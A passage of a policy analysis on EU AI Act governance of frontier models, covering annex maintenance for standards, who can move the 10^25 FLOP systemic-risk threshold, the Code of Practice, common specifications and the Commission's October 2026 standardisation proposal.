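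The history of FIPS 140-2 supports this objection. The core text stayed the same between 2019 and 2023, but NIST maintained the annexes and also updated its guidance on how to apply the standard seventeen times. In August 2020 it used this guidance to stop vendors from claiming compliance for FF3, an encryption method with a known vulnerability. The publication that defines FF3 is still in NIST's list of approved functions, without a warning. A vendor that had read the standard and the annex but not the guidance would have missed the change. An AI annex could have the same problem if its maintainers settled awkward questions in explanatory notes that never reached the Commission. To prevent this, the core could state that only the annex itself affects the presumption.

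Another safeguard is to limit what the annex may contain. The core would list the risks that companies must test for, and the annex could only set out how to test for them. Adding a risk, dropping one or setting a pass mark would take a full amendment. This would stop the maintainers from quietly abolishing the tests for biological weapons, but it would not confine them to technical choices. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above 50% on ExploitBench but far below 50% on the version with recent vulnerabilities. If the maintainers replaced the first test with the second, an unchanged pass mark of 50% in the core would no longer catch that model. A new version of such a test would therefore need the same comparison on older models as a new set of hidden tasks.

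Public comment helps too. One EUCC draft was open for four weeks and the other for two months, which is enough for a laboratory with specialists but short for a consumer group that has to find one. ASHRAE's duty to tell people what became of their proposals is worth copying, although thirteen months is far too long for an annex that changes twice a year. Three months would be more suitable. The maintainers should disclose who employs them and publish a reason for every change. Outsiders can't tell a correction from a change of policy in a log like NIST's, which gives only the date and the document.

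Companies need some protection from the maintainers' mistakes. In the EUCC, an evaluation body can ask the national authority for permission not to apply a document in exceptional cases, and it cannot issue a certificate until the authority decides. The AI Office could similarly allow a provider to use another method if the listed one does not suit its model. It should publish these decisions, because otherwise large companies with good lawyers would get exceptions that other providers could not see.

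None of these measures restores the broad agreement behind a full standard. JTC 21 could partly restore it by putting the whole annex through a normal enquiry and vote every two years, while the six-monthly updates continued. If the national bodies rejected an entry, it would close on its next end date. Two years is a long time in this field, so companies would already have relied on a rejected entry for many assessments. But the maintainers would know that a larger group would review their work, and a trade union or consumer association that cannot follow every update could save its money for that review.

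## Who can move the compute threshold, and what changes when it moves?

Article 51 of the AI Act determines which frontier models a company has to evaluate, because it defines the systemic-risk category. A standard and its annexes then set out how the company should evaluate them. The main test for the category is a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute. The Commission can change this threshold by delegated act, without CEN, CENELEC or JTC 21. Governments have pressed it to do so since January 2025, but the threshold has not changed.

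### Two presumptions that work in opposite directions

Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" unless the provider shows otherwise. The separate presumption of conformity concerns the provider's conduct, and the authority bears the burden of proof.

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and tests it according to a cited standard. It has to test the model because of the threshold, and the authorities accept the tests because of the standard. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the company would normally no longer have to test the model under Article 55, though it would still have the duties that Article 53 places on all providers. The standard would stay the same, and companies with larger models would keep their presumption of conformity.

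The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level will rise as models improve. But the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until somebody amends it, so it describes the most advanced models less well as companies train bigger ones.

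The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that any model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the category, even if its training compute is below the threshold. But under the Commission's guidelines, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the threshold or the provider substantially modifies a model already in the category. The Commission has to find any other qualifying models itself.

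### Counting the operations

A provider has to estimate the compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. For many language models, a short formula is accurate enough:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Two examples, which match the sizes of two of Meta's Llama models, fall on different sides of the threshold:

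- 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula works for models that use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with 37 billion parameters. A regulator who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

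A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reach. A company running 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in a little under ten months.

The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so if a provider reports a figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. Most companies can plan to avoid this range, because they know in advance how many chips they will have and for how long.

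The guidelines also specify which compute counts toward the threshold. A company must include the compute it used to generate private training data, including any samples it discarded. It may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers during training. In distillation, where a small model learns from a larger "parent" model, it may also leave out the parent's training. If a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model from a parent trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the small model stays below the threshold.

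The Commission can therefore move the boundary without changing the number. If it decided to count the parent model's training compute, many small models would enter the category, and neither Parliament nor Council could veto the change. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows the guidelines when it enforces the Act. It opened the consultation on the current guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published them on 18 July, so it could probably change the counting rules in about three months. That is quick, but a company that had planned a training run around the old rules would have little protection.

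The European Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines so far. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them 18 July 2025 and still offered that version in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes the contents of the 2025 version, so the law firm probably got the dates wrong.

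### Arguing a model out of the category

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue, with its notification, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. For example, it might show that the model scores far below the best models on benchmarks. If training has not finished, the provider can submit forecasts. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the European Commission treats safeguards as a way to fulfil the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

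The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider can see a draft and respond before the Commission rejects its arguments. It must comply with Article 55 in the meantime, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

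A company that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would have a fairly strong case for exemption, because the leading companies have been using far more compute. It would still have to plan for the full duties, since it couldn't know when it started training whether the Commission would agree. The Commission would also have to examine each such model separately, whereas a higher threshold would exempt them all at once.

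### Bringing a model in

The Commission can also designate a model that does not cross the threshold. It may do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
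- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

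Designation can catch a model that reaches the frontier with unusually little compute. A compute threshold could do this only if it were low enough to catch hundreds of harmless models too. But designation is much harder to predict. A company can quickly calculate its training compute, but the only other number in Annex XIII is the 10,000 business users, and the annex does not specify how much weight each criterion has. A small company with an efficient model might learn that it had entered the category only after its customers had started to depend on the model.

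### Who would leave at 10^26?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, with numerical estimates for 25 of them. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, only two of those 25 would clearly or probably remain above it. The table shows some of the listed models.

| Model | Company | Estimated training compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
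| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |

Some of these estimates are rough. Many companies don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model might also leave the list. Another eight listed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate at all.

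The list also predates the strongest models of 2026, some of which would surely stay in the category at 10^26. It is more useful for showing who would benefit from the change. Mistral is the only EU company on the list, and both of its models would fall below the new threshold. Most companies that would benefit are American or Chinese, but they have, or will soon have, larger models that keep them in the category. Mistral could be left with no model classified as having systemic risk, at least until it trained a larger one.

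### Larger training runs and better algorithms

The most obvious reason to raise the threshold is that training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines the historical growth of the largest training run, a factor of 4.6 a year, with forecasts of investment and of the number of new models. In its middle projection, about 30 notable models will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projections range from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030, and they leave out models that few people use or cite.

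The category would be larger still at the present threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The Commission would then receive notifications for many models that are not among the most advanced, and officials would have less time to read the safety reports of the few that are. The Commission could raise the threshold to 10^26, but it would soon need to raise it again if the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, which is tenfold in about 18 months.

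Other developments are reasons to lower the threshold. Companies keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company can match a model that took 10^25 FLOP two years earlier with an eighth of the compute. Qwen-2.5 72B may be an example. Alibaba trained it with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, but Epoch AI would have guessed 1.5 × 10^25 from its benchmark scores. That gap is within the method's usual error, so it is only weak evidence by itself.

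According to a comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025, many models had probably crossed the threshold, and DeepSeek had shown that a company could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

Companies also improve results by using more compute after training, so that the model can work on a question for longer before it answers. The threshold does not count this compute. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied widely with the reasoning effort allowed, although its training compute was the same. For similar reasons, Epoch AI does not try to infer the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their scores.

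These pressures lead to very different numbers. If the threshold starts at 10^25, then after two years the Commission would have to raise it to about 2.1 × 10^26 to keep pace with the largest training runs, or lower it to about 1.3 × 10^24 to keep catching models with the same abilities as before. The second number is roughly 170 times smaller than the first.

So the Commission has to know what the threshold is for. The Act's definition favours raising it, because the definition concerns the most advanced models of the day. A serious objection to that definition is that a model that can help a novice break into a hospital's network remains dangerous after better models appear. But by then the hospital may also have better models for its defence, and the novice will probably prefer the newest model available. This reply is more convincing for cyber attacks, where defenders can repair software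 within days, than for biological weapons, where better defences may take years.

A sensible answer would be to raise the compute threshold and add a separate criterion for dangerous abilities. The Commission could do both in one delegated act, because Article 51(3) lets it amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators". For instance, the act could keep the presumption for any model above 10^26 FLOP and extend it to smaller models that can turn recently disclosed software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

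If extra duties depend on test results, a provider will learn whether they apply much later than it would from training compute. It may have spent millions of euros on training by then. It would also be tempted to test the model badly. Like a standard, the delegated act should describe the ability being tested and leave the tests to a maintained list.

### The delegated act, step by step

Under a delegated act, the Commission drafts and adopts the change, and Parliament and Council can only accept or reject it as a whole. Article 97, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state first. The Commission also normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adoption, Parliament and Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can stop the act by objecting, which requires a majority of all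 members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

The three-month objection period is the only part with a length fixed by law. The other times in this table are estimates.

| Step | Likely length |
|---|---|
| AI Office collects evidence and writes a draft | 3 months |
| National experts and the public comment | 2 months |
| Commission revises, translates and adopts the act | 2 months |
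| Parliament and Council may object | 3 months, or 6 if extended |
| Publication in the Official Journal and entry into force | 1 month |

The total is eleven months, or fourteen with an extension, though Parliament and Council could shorten it by telling the Commission early that they will not object. The process is no faster than the accelerated amendment of a standard, which could take eight months, and it takes more than twice as long as updates to the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme. The delay would be a serious problem for a named benchmark. If the Commission had started work on a delegated act the day Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark would have saturated about three months after the act took effect.

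The number would also become outdated in the meantime. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest training run becomes about four times as large in eleven months. The Commission should therefore choose a number that suits the date the act takes effect, not the date drafting starts.

The procedure helps companies because the draft is public, the final text is free to read in the Official Journal, and at least a few months normally pass between adoption and legal effect. Raising the threshold hardly requires more notice, because it only removes duties. If the Commission lowered the threshold or added a new indicator, it should give companies longer, since training runs take months to plan and complete. It would also have to decide how to treat models already on the market.

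Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the thresholds only so that they "reflect the state of the art". The Commission could defend a higher threshold by pointing to the growth of training runs, but not merely by saying that European companies need relief. If it gave reasons that the article doesn't allow, somebody with standing could ask the EU courts to annul the change.

### Two years of requests

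France asked the Commission to set a new threshold and new criteria by 2 August 2025, before the duties applied (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By that summer, Germany had joined the request for a revision, and both governments wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Some experts also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent voice on its risks. They wanted to combine it with a mechanism for rebutting the classification, although Article 52 already contains one.

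The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital laws, and the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026 did not change Article 51.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised", though it was unclear whether this meant postponing them beyond 2026. This order is risky because, if the Commission raised the threshold before working on the criteria, efficient models below the new threshold could escape attention unless officials designated them one by one.

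Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged one, and that tens of models would probably cross the existing threshold in the coming months. Even if officials had started the procedure in February, a new threshold would probably not have taken effect before January 2027.

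There is no sign of a change so far. In late November 2026 the AI Act Service Desk still listed the threshold as 10^25, based on the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July. That version would not show a delegated act that Parliament and Council were still examining, but no public draft or adopted act has been found. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary" but sets no deadline. By contrast, as Mayer Brown points out, the 2026 amendments require it to adopt delegated acts on AI in machinery by 2 August 2028.

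The delay matters more now than it did in 2025, because companies in the category risk fines. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Commission has been able to investigate and penalise providers since 2 August 2026. She quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who wants the Commission to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. It can do this under the present threshold by choosing its cases carefully. The AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, so a company with an outdated model just above 10^25 is unlikely to be its first target.

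But such a company cannot rely on the regulator's patience, and it has the same legal duties as a company with a model twenty times as large. The old threshold is clear, which is good for legal certainty, but it matches the Act's own definition less and less.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company avoids them even if it trains a very large model. The AI Act has no similar exception for small companies.

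The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It recommends changes to the legislature, which decides whether to pass a new law. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. The AI Act would benefit from similar questions for any new indicator. Training compute would do well on the first question, while a benchmark score would do badly.

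New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, including its revenue test. The definition is in the statute, so the state legislature would normally have to amend it. The bill the legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. That is almost the opposite of the EU's counting rule for distillation, and it shows that lawmakers can address small, efficient models while still using compute as a measure.

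In principle, the EU can move faster than either state. A Californian recommendation made in January 2027 would have to go through a full legislative session, so it would probably not become law until January 2028, and the legislature may ignore it. But California has a fixed date on which someone must publicly say whether the threshold still makes sense.

### A threshold with a timetable

The Commission could combine its faster procedure with a yearly review that sets the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. In mid-2025, when that run was Grok-3's, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates would have been at or above it, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The number of new models in the category would grow slowly. Epoch AI expects companies to release about 11 notable models in 2030 that use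 at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, with a range of 3 to 56 in its extreme scenarios. It expects more than 200 models to have crossed 10^26 by then.

The Commission is well placed to do the calculation because providers have to report their compute when they notify it. But it could not let the threshold follow the largest run automatically, because companies would then have to guess their competitors' plans to know whether they had extra duties, and one enormous training run could remove dozens of models from the category overnight. It would be better to announce a rounded number every January, limit how far it can rise in a year, and apply it to training runs that begin at least six months later.

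It is debatable whether the power to "amend the thresholds" would allow the Commission to write such a formula into Article 51. Adopting a new delegated act with a plain number each time would be safer. If each act takes eleven months, yearly updates would require officials to start on the next number almost as soon as the last one took effect, so an update every two years may be more realistic. The Commission would then need to set each number high enough to last, and use designation for capable models that fell below it.

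## What can companies rely on while a standard is missing or being rewritten?

Providers above the Commission's compute threshold already have to evaluate their models, but they have no harmonised standard to follow. For now, they can rely on the Code of Practice. The AI Act also allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to produce standards. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards, which might give legal weight to lighter documents while committees finish full standards.

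| Instrument | Who writes it | How long it takes | What a provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office | A little over nine months for the first version | An accepted way to show compliance, but no presumption |
| Common specification | The Commission, with a vote by member states | Perhaps a year, but only after a request to the standards bodies has failed | A presumption of conformity |
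| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | 41 months for EN 18286 | A presumption of conformity, once cited |
| Interim document under the 2026 proposal | Standards bodies | Perhaps 18 to 24 months | Support for conformity, if the proposal becomes law |

### What the Code of Practice gives a provider

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. They began in September 2024, collected comments from nearly a thousand participants and published the final text in July 2025. JTC 21 and the Commission needed more than four times as long for EN 18286. The experts had the large advantage of deciding for themselves what to do with each comment, whereas a standards committee has to reach consensus.

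Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models. A third, on safety and security, describes how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and in 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined to sign.

Unlike a cited standard, the Code does not shift the burden of proof. If the AI Office doubted a signatory's tests for cyber attacks, the company would have to show that it kept its commitments, and the AI Office could still argue that the tests fell short.

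Signatories do get more predictable enforcement. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission promised to focus on whether they keep their commitments. It told other providers to expect more requests for information and suggested that they compare their measures with the Code's. When it sets a fine, it must also take into account the company's commitments under a code.

The Code can play this role only "until a harmonised standard is published", and the AI Act has no rule for what happens if that standard later fails. If the Commission cited a standard in 2030 and withdrew the citation in 2032 because its tests no longer suited newer models, a literal reading of the Act would mean that the Code's role had ended in 2030 and did not resume. A company could still present the Code's measures as "alternative adequate means of compliance", but the Commission would have to assess them again. The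 Commission could spare companies this uncertainty by announcing, when it withdraws a citation, which measures it will accept in the meantime.

### Commitments that keep up by themselves

The safety chapter names no benchmark that a company must run. Several of its commitments instead require companies to keep up with the field or to repeat their work. A signatory must

- evaluate its models with methods that are at least state of the art, and give the testers enough time, tools and computing power to bring out what a model can do;
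- run lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute;
- reassess its safety framework, the document that explains how it judges and limits systemic risks, at least every twelve months once it has a model on the market;
- send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed.

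A company that relied on ExploitBench alone could have met the first commitment while that test still separated strong models from weak ones. Once GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, a company with a similar model needed a harder test, even though the Code had not changed. By contrast, a dated edition of a standard would have kept protecting a company that used the old test.

However, the Code gives no date on which a method stops being good enough. It also sets a demanding level, because it defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. A company that tests its model the same way as all its competitors may therefore fall short, and may find out only when the AI Office objects. Two companies with equivalent models can also choose different tests and reach opposite conclusions, as they could under a standard made up of process duties.

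### Reviews and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code, particularly when new standards emerge, but it sets no timetable. The Commission has announced reviews at least every two years, so the first is due by the summer of 2027. There is no sign of a revised version from 2026.

Two years is probably acceptable for commitments of this kind, though it would be far too long for a list of benchmarks. The larger problem is that the Act has no transition rule for codes. If the AI Office published a new version in 2027, a signatory halfway through an evaluation could not tell from the law how long the old version still counted.

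Between reviews, companies that have signed the Code discuss how to apply it with the AI Office, which chairs their Signatory Taskforce. The Taskforce's March 2026 meeting dealt with risk forecasts and harmful manipulation, two subjects on which the Code gives companies a lot of discretion.

For these forecasts, signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers and estimate when their own models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Suppose two companies each have a model with a time horizon of 16 hours, and both place the next tier at 128 hours, which is three doublings away. One assumes that horizons double every four months and expects to reach the tier in a year. The other assumes they double every seven months and expects to reach it in 21 months. The second company could easily still be planning its safeguards when it needs them. The Code allows companies to draw on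 joint forecasts, and by preparing one, the two companies would at least discover that they assume different doubling times.

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over a model. A tester can check whether a model's attack on a computer works, but nobody can ethically run a trial in which a model misleads real voters before an election. Companies have to use small experiments or simulated people instead, and the results may not carry over to real life. Agreement on which experiments are informative would help companies more with manipulation than with cyber attacks.

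The Taskforce cannot change the Code or bind anyone. However, an interpretation that the regulator and most of the large providers agree on will probably work much like a rule, and consumer groups and trade unions have no part in the Taskforce's discussions. Companies that did not sign the Code would also want to know about any such interpretation. The AI Office should publish it, with reasons, before relying on it.

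### When the Commission may write common specifications

Common specifications would give companies the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can adopt them for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, but only if it has first asked the European standardisation organisations for a harmonised standard. One of four things must then have happened:

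- none of them accepted the request;
- they missed the deadline;
- the standard does not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard that covers the same duties, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period.

The Commission cannot adopt common specifications for frontier models today because it has never requested a standard for them. By waiting to see how the Code works before requesting one, it has also delayed when it could use common specifications as a fallback.

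Suppose the Commission sends the standardisation organisations a request in January 2027 and gives them 23 months, as it did for the first AI standards. The deadline would then be December 2028. Before officials may draft the fallback specifications, they must inform a committee of member states that the conditions are met. They must also consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies and civil society, and get a second committee's approval. If all this takes a year, the specifications would be ready at the end of 2029. A standard that progressed as fast as EN 18286 would follow in June 2030, and CEN and CENELEC could reasonably argue that the Commission should wait for it. The standardisation organisations have a month to turn the request down. If they did, the specifications could be ready by about February 2028.

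A company that follows common specifications is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. A company that uses its own method must justify that it is at least equivalent, so companies are under more pressure to follow common specifications than to follow a harmonised standard. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard for the same duties, it must repeal the specifications, or the parts that overlap. Article 41 sets no period during which both remain valid, so a company that had built its tests around the specifications would depend on the repeal date the Commission chose.

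The conditions also make common specifications almost useless when a standard goes out of date. As long as the old edition is cited, the Commission cannot adopt specifications for the same duties, even if every frontier model passes the standard's tests. It would have to withdraw the citation first, and companies would then have no presumption of conformity until a new standard or common specifications replaced the old edition.

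EU governments have been willing to accept a looser condition elsewhere. In 2025 the Commission proposed the Omnibus IV package, which would add common specifications to more product laws. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the Council wanted the specifications used only when harmonised standards are "not available or insufficient". If Article 41 contained the word "insufficient", the Commission could replace obsolete tests while the standards committee worked on a new edition.

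### Should officials write test methods?

Speed and accountability are good arguments for common specifications once the conditions are met. The Commission took less than five months to bring an update to the annex of its cybersecurity certification scheme from draft to legal effect, and it could amend common specifications by a similar procedure. The Commission answers to Parliament, national governments vote on the specifications, anyone can read them free in the Official Journal, and the EU courts can annul them. The public has less control over who writes a harmonised standard.

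The Commission has also written detailed test requirements before. In July 2022 it adopted common specifications for high-risk medical tests, including HIV tests. These set out how many samples a manufacturer must test and how accurate the results must be. Manufacturers had two years before they had to apply them.

But laboratories had been testing blood for HIV for decades by then, while few people know how to test frontier models, and most of them work for AI companies, specialised non-profits and government institutes. The Commission would have to hire some of them or use their work. It could do this for one narrow subject, but hardly for the whole system of harmonised standards. The single market relies on more than 3,600 such standards, according to a Commission document published by Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's committee on European affairs.

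Industry groups fear that officials will use the fallback too readily. In UNE's *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications*, they warn that the plans in Omnibus IV would create "a parallel structure" and undermine the partnership between public authorities and industry. KAN, a German organisation for occupational safety in standardisation, had already published a critical assessment in October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. The companies that sign such statements have an interest in the outcome, because they have more influence in a standards committee than in a Commission office. Still, a company may be less willing to lend its best engineers to a committee if officials might replace the committee's work.

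*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), raises a more specific objection about copyright. The Commission may want to use material from international standards, whose publishers hold the copyright. If it leaves the material out, European rules diverge from those elsewhere, but if it copies the material without payment, it risks legal disputes and strains cooperation with the publishers. Copyright restrictions have already kept some international standards from reaching the Commission. The brief also finds the procedures for drafting common specifications unclear and calls for safeguards.

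This objection is weaker for frontier models than for machinery or toys, because there is little settled international text on how to test them. The Commission could describe a method in its own words and use tasks released under an open licence. Copyright would become a problem if the Commission wanted to use a benchmark whose owner keeps the tasks secret. An international committee could also adopt a different method later, and an American company would then have to test the same model twice.

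### The proposal of October 2026

The Commission has also proposed to change the standards system itself, in a draft regulation published on 6 October 2026 that would replace the 2012 one. It had evaluated the old rules in July 2025 and consulted the public that autumn, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary of a hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions.

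EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) sets out the main changes. The Commission wants to

- set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests;
- make greater use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions and safeguards;
- let interim documents support conformity while committees finish the full standards;
- bring in other standards organisations when a need is urgent or highly specialised;
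- clarify that common specifications are a targeted fallback.

It estimates that the measures would together cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Eunews describes the deadlines as binding and says the Commission would monitor progress in real time on a digital platform. It also reports that businesses would save an estimated €300 million a year in compliance costs.

A binding deadline will achieve little if nothing happens when a committee misses it. CEN and CENELEC finished none of the first AI standards by their original deadline. The most credible consequence is for the Commission to adopt a common specification, since a missed deadline is already one of the conditions for doing so under Article 41 of the EU AI Act. For the threat to work, the Commission would need enough experts to write the specification.

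The interim documents could help frontier AI more than the deadlines could. The small-business associations read this part of the proposal as letting the Commission cite Technical Specifications, which are lighter documents that CEN and CENELEC can finish in 18 months at best. At present, companies that try out a test method from a Technical Specification get no presumption of conformity for it.

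It is uncertain whether the new rules would give companies a presumption of conformity for following interim documents. Article 40 of the AI Act gives that presumption only for harmonised standards, so legislators would have to define the interim documents as harmonised standards or amend the Act. Otherwise, "support conformity" might mean only that a company can use the document as evidence, which would put it in roughly the same position as the Code does now.

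The current regulation offers no clear way for the Commission to give legal effect to a numbered version of an evaluation catalogue. Whether it could do so under the plan for outside specifications will depend on the conditions and safeguards, above all on whether the Commission has to examine each new version before companies can rely on it.

The Commission could also send requests to other standards organisations, but would first have to consult CEN, CENELEC and ETSI and then designate the new organisations. Frontier testing is a good candidate because the need is urgent and highly specialised. But an organisation such as MLCommons, whose members include large technology companies, would raise the same concerns about industry influence as JTC 21, and it has less experience than JTC 21 of representing groups outside the industry.

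### Who welcomes the proposal, and who worries

Open-source groups have the most to gain, because many software standards come from organisations outside the official system. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technologies, and lists slow adaptation to software among the weaknesses of the present rules. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies, expects in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) that requests to other bodies will speed up the work and reduce delays at the three official bodies. But it points out that the procedure for common specifications differs from the one in Omnibus IV, and wants a single approach with common specifications as a last resort.

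Small firms are more cautious. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation warn that common specifications and newly designated bodies could fragment the system if the Commission uses them as more than a last resort. Small companies have trouble following one committee, let alone several organisations with different procedures. The associations also fear losing money and influence, because the proposal seems to limit their role to standards that support EU legislation. But they like the idea of citing Technical Specifications, which could give their members a presumption of conformity sooner.

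The standards bodies' stake is also largely financial. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission wants free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories, in line with the recent court rulings. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, so someone would have to replace part of that income. The small-business associations ask the legislators not to take the replacement money from the funds that help their experts attend committees. Orgalim, which represents manufacturers in Europe's technology industries, argued before the proposal appeared that the revised regulation must stay consistent with the EU's general framework for product legislation and its market surveillance regulation.

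In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC demanded that EU law exclude some subjects from standardisation, such as the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights. For frontier AI, a committee could then decide how to measure a model's ability to manipulate people, but legislators would decide how much manipulation was acceptable. Faster procedures make that boundary more important, because a small group can settle a value judgement before others notice.

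The Commission would also require standards organisations to publish a list of the interested parties who take part in developing each standard, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. This would settle part of the old dispute over who sits in JTC 21, though the list would help less if consultants could still hide their clients.

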